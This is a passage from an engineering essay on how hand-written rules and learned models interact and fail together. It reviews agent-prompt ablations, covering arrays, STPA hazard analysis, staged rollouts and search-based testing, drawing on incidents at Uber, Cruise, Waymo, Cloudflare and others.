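*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) studies a case closer to hand-written rules. Liu wrote five blocks of instructions for language-model agents, on planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and self-checking, and tested all 32 combinations on 100 questions that required combining facts. Liu scored the answers with F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 1.

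| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool instructions only | 0.284 | 0.369 |
| Tool and self-checking instructions | 0.212 | 0.441 |

The same instruction lowered the small model's score by 0.072 and raised the large model's by 0.072, an interaction of 0.144. In ten repeats with the small model, the loss was smaller, 0.040, but statistically significant. Liu ran the large model only once, so the gain is less certain. Both models are also old. Liu reports that with Claude Haiku 4.5, agents with one to five blocks scored almost the same, between 0.395 and 0.398.

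Liu also found that adding up the separate effects of the five blocks explains 91.6% of the variation in the small model's scores, and concluded that developers can assess components independently. That conclusion is too strong. Tool instructions alone account for about 86% of the variation, partly because they told the model how to submit an answer, so the 91.6% is weak evidence of how the other four blocks combine. Structured reasoning and self-checking each lowered the score when Liu added them to the tool instructions, to 0.217 and 0.212, but adding both gave 0.271. That is 0.126 higher than the 0.145 expected if their effects simply added up, though the difference shrank to 0.045 in the ten repeats.

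### Replay and ablation

The easiest way to look for an interaction is to run recorded inputs through the system with a rule on and again with it off. Engineers don't need correct answers to start, because they can inspect the cases where the output changes. Uber could have replayed old drives with and without the rule that discarded history. Its operators had met jaywalkers on test drives, so the recordings probably contained people whose predicted paths would have differed between the two runs.

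Replay is less useful when the recordings lack the dangerous situation. Cruise probably had no recording of a person lying against the bumper, so engineers would have had to construct that scene. Replaying one Waymo car at a time could not produce a queue for remote staff. In payments, a replay shows which decisions change but not whether a blocked payment was fraudulent. Determining that requires held-out traffic. Recordings also stop being useful once the system's new actions would have changed what happened next.

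Ablation exposed the length limit in Claude Code. But as with the three lines that xAI blamed, removing one component at a time cannot separate individual effects from joint ones. For this reason, *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested 8 of the 16 combinations of its four components, chosen to keep each component's average effect separate from the effects of pairs. Testing half the combinations takes fewer runs, but it cannot distinguish the interaction between two components from the interaction between the other two.

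### Testing combinations

With n rules that can each be on or off, there are 2ⁿ combinations but only n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Mason divided Claude Code's prompt into 56 blocks, which would give about 72 quadrillion combinations and 1,540 pairs.

Combination testing uses this difference. *TestifAI* (2026) describes its main tool, the covering array, a small set of tests in which every combination of settings for any two factors appears at least once. For a system with an old and a new version of three parts, four tests are enough:

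| Test | Model | Threshold | Fallback rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Old | Old |
| 2 | Old | New | New |
| 3 | New | Old | New |
| 4 | New | New | Old |

Any two columns contain all four pairings of old and new. However, the array leaves out the combination of three new parts, which is probably the one the company wants to release, so engineers should add it.

For 56 blocks that can each be present or absent, only nine versions of the prompt are needed to test every combination of present and absent for each pair. Testing these nine may reveal a crash, but it cannot identify which pair lowered a score by 3%. Measuring such effects means estimating 1,597 numbers (an average score, 56 individual effects and 1,540 pair effects), which requires at least 1,597 versions. Each version would then have to be run on thousands of tasks to detect a small loss.

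*TestifAI* also notes that the method assumes most failures need only a few factors. Cloudflare's wrongful blocks fit this assumption, since a zero score and a rule such as "below 30" were enough to cause them. The dragging in San Francisco involved at least three factors (a person in front of the car, a wrong estimate of the impact's location and a map error), so testing only pairs of factors could have missed it.

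Reading pairs of blocks takes less work than running them. Applying Mason's five checks to every pair of the 56 blocks would have taken about 15,680 evaluations. Mason reduced this to between 100 and 200 by comparing only blocks with related topics and suitable types of instruction. According to Mason, a program could have found 20 of the 21 patterns by comparing labels and wording, without a language model. But the labels came from a person, so the method is less automatic than this suggests.

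Mason's wider exploration of three agents' prompts cost 27 cents in model fees. One of the agents, Google's Gemini CLI, has a tool for saving a user's preferences and a separate instruction for summarising long conversations. The summary format has no field for saved preferences, so Mason concluded that the agent would lose them, although each part works as intended. Testing either part alone would miss such a gap. But Mason inferred the loss from the prompt's text and did not demonstrate it in a running session.

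### Hazard analysis of the whole system

All these tests require someone to choose the inputs. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method associated with the engineer Nancy Leveson, helps to find situations worth testing. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, with the commands and the information that pass between them. For every command, they ask whether harm could follow if the controller:

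- does not give it,
- gives it in the wrong situation,
- gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order, or
- stops it too soon or continues it too long.

They then look for ways in which each of these could happen, including false information about the state of the world.

For Cruise, the command "pull over" is harmful when a person is under the car. Asking how the software could give that command points to a wrong estimate of the person's position and to remote staff who connect only after the car has moved. For Waymo, permission to proceed can come too late, which raises the question of how many cars might request it at once. Uber's braking command also came too late. The method covers people, queues and procedures as well as software, so it suits Waymo's failure better than tests of a single car do.

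These answers are easy to find in hindsight. An analysis before the incidents would have produced many other scenarios, and STPA gives no probabilities for ranking them. It also cannot predict how a 25-word limit would affect coding scores, which only an experiment can measure. STPA is therefore most useful for deciding which tests to build.

Older methods analyse one component failure or one deviation at a time. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that for AI agents these methods remain valid within a limited scope, such as a single tool call, but that their results do not together support a claim about an agent's whole run. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) explains that evidence about components carries over to a whole system when designers have fixed the interfaces in advance and know how the parts affect one another. But when one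 agent writes text that another interprets, the content of the interface exists only at run time. Combining a system prompt with strangers' posts, as in Grok, creates a similar problem.

### Gradual release and limits on assumptions

A gradual release exposes a new combination of rules and model to a small share of real users. It works well when failures are frequent and visible. If xAI had sent its July update to 1% of conversations, the bot would have written about 6,000 replies a day under the new instructions. At the invented rate used earlier for a day with many provocateurs, about 90 of those replies would have been offensive.

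But a small release would probably not have revealed Cruise's fault, which the company expected to recur at most once in 10 million miles. Waymo might have wrongly concluded from a small release that its rule was safe, because the rule was harmless in a small fleet. Engineers also have to monitor the right quantity. Cloudflare's zero scores caused no server errors, so monitoring only those errors would have missed them.

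Some faults require restricting what a rule may assume rather than adding another test. The bot-blocking rule could first check that a score lies between 1 and 99 and follow a separate, deliberate policy if it does not. Uber later changed its prediction software to keep an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. A car waiting for remote staff could have a time limit, after which it looks for a safe place to park. These restrictions reduce the situations in which the model's output can cause the rule to act wrongly, but each adds another rule to test.

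Kästner and colleagues recommend a related kind of test from ordinary software. A blog might have one plugin that inserts the weather and another that turns punctuation into smiley faces. The developer of the weather plugin can supply a test that must pass whatever else is installed, and the test fails if the smiley plugin garbles the weather tag. Similarly, the author of a blocking rule could supply a test in which the score is missing, and Cloudflare could run it whenever the scoring software changed.

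### Automated search for failures

Engineers can also use a program to search for dangerous situations. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) describes such a search on two versions of a driving system from the Luxembourg company IEE. Both combined cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. These features sometimes issued conflicting commands, and each version had its own hand-written rules for choosing between them.

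The search program varied the starting positions and speeds of the car, a vehicle ahead and a pedestrian, the position of a traffic sign, and the amount of fog. It simulated each scenario, kept those closest to a failure, then combined and altered them to make new ones. It judged scenarios by whether they used a new branch of the rules, how close they came to breaking a safety requirement, and how close one feature came to overriding another unsafely.

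A failure counted as an interaction only if the full system broke a requirement that the responsible feature satisfied when run alone in the same scenario. The definition therefore requires comparing a component test with a system test.

| Search guided by | Failures found in version 1 | Failures found in version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches of the rules only | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Branches and safety requirements | 2.1 | 2.8 |
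| Branches, requirements and unsafe overriding | 5.9 | 7.2 |

The figures are averages over 20 runs of 12 hours each. All the runs, even those that found almost no failures, executed every branch in the rules. Full branch coverage, a common target for software tests, is thus very weak evidence that a set of rules is safe. IEE's engineers reviewed four randomly chosen failures and confirmed that all were real interactions they had not known about.

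A follow-up paper, *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2020), describes a program that repairs such rules. Each of the two systems had 204 rules, which acted on the output of software that included a learned object classifier. In one failure, the car ignored a speed-limit sign while following a faster vehicle, because the rule for following traffic came before the rule for signs. The program swapped the two rules and made the sign rule take effect further from the sign.

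The six known failures came from wrong thresholds or conditions, wrong order, or both. The program fixed all of them in each of its 20 runs per system, averaging 5 hours for one system and 11 for the other. When engineers suggested repairs themselves, they almost always proposed adding rules, but they later agreed that changing existing rules was better because a large set is hard to maintain.

A successful repair had to pass only nine tests for one system and seven for the other, so it may have introduced faults elsewhere. The search also kept the classifier fixed, so a new classifier could make the repaired thresholds wrong again. Engineers would have to repeat the search after each update.

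*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) extends the search to several automated cars. In one example, an automated car avoids a vehicle that follows a fixed script, but when both vehicles are automated, with the same starting points and destinations, they collide because each reacts to the other. The paper's tool, EVITA, detects when a car changes its planned path and looks for a likely cause nearby. It then searches for scenarios with many different reactions and as few cars as possible. In tests on Baidu's Apollo and a second driving program, EVITA triggered a wider variety of interactions than an earlier tool.

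These interactions are between vehicles rather than between rules and models. The preference for few cars suits a search for collisions, but it would make the search less likely to find a backlog like Waymo's, which appears only when hundreds of cars need help.

### Rules in real code

Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, is one example of a large system that combines rules and models. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), a study by Peng and colleagues found that hand-written code filters out invalid outputs from neural networks and compensates for imperfect ones. Some networks take their input from another network or from the combined outputs of several. The survey reports 28 networks, while Kästner and colleagues, citing the same study, mention 18 learned models. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021) reports that the study also found Apollo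 lacked adequate tests of the whole system.

Smaller products seem to test even less. *The Product Beyond the Model* (2023) identified 262 open-source products with learned components among more than half a million related projects on GitHub and examined 30 of those products closely. Few tested their models or monitored them in use, and the code for the models was unusually entangled with the rest of the program. Many of the projects resembled start-ups, so the findings may not apply to large companies.

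These studies indicate that rules acting on model outputs are a normal part of such software. They do not measure how many of those rules would fail after a model update, so the frequency of the problem is unknown.

### Replacing rules with learning

If rules and models work badly together, engineers could train one model to do the whole task. Kästner and colleagues note that splitting a machine-learning problem into parts is a choice, and that some researchers train a single network to turn camera images directly into steering commands. This end-to-end learning would address the mismatch that Wu and colleagues found, because errors in detecting cars would influence how the network learns distance.

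Some recent results support relying more on learned behaviour. In 2026, Anthropic cut most of Claude Code's system prompt for its newest models without lowering coding scores. Liu's additional instruction blocks made almost no difference to Claude Haiku 4.5. In groups of three, Gadipudi and colleagues' robots learned to avoid collisions without their safety filter.

But the same policies sometimes failed in larger groups, and although they ran without the filter, they had needed to learn from its corrections in training. Anthropic and OpenAI also added classifiers and routing rules around their most capable models in 2026, because they did not want to depend on the models' own behaviour for dangerous requests.

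Joint training also has practical limits. Wu and colleagues point out that some models come from outside suppliers, others need updates at different times, and downstream tasks may have conflicting goals. In their experiment, car detection needed accurate depth estimates at long range, while the pedestrian test depended on those at short range. Someone would still have to decide how much each task counts when training a network jointly.

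A single end-to-end network would also be harder to investigate. The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash in detail because Uber's software recorded a label and a predicted path at each stage, and Uber could then change individual rules. An end-to-end network might not produce such intermediate results.

An end-to-end driving model would not remove every rule either. A company would still have to decide what a car does when the model's confidence is low, how long it waits for help and how many staff are on duty. Waymo's backlog could have occurred with such a model if the cars had sent confirmation requests as often.
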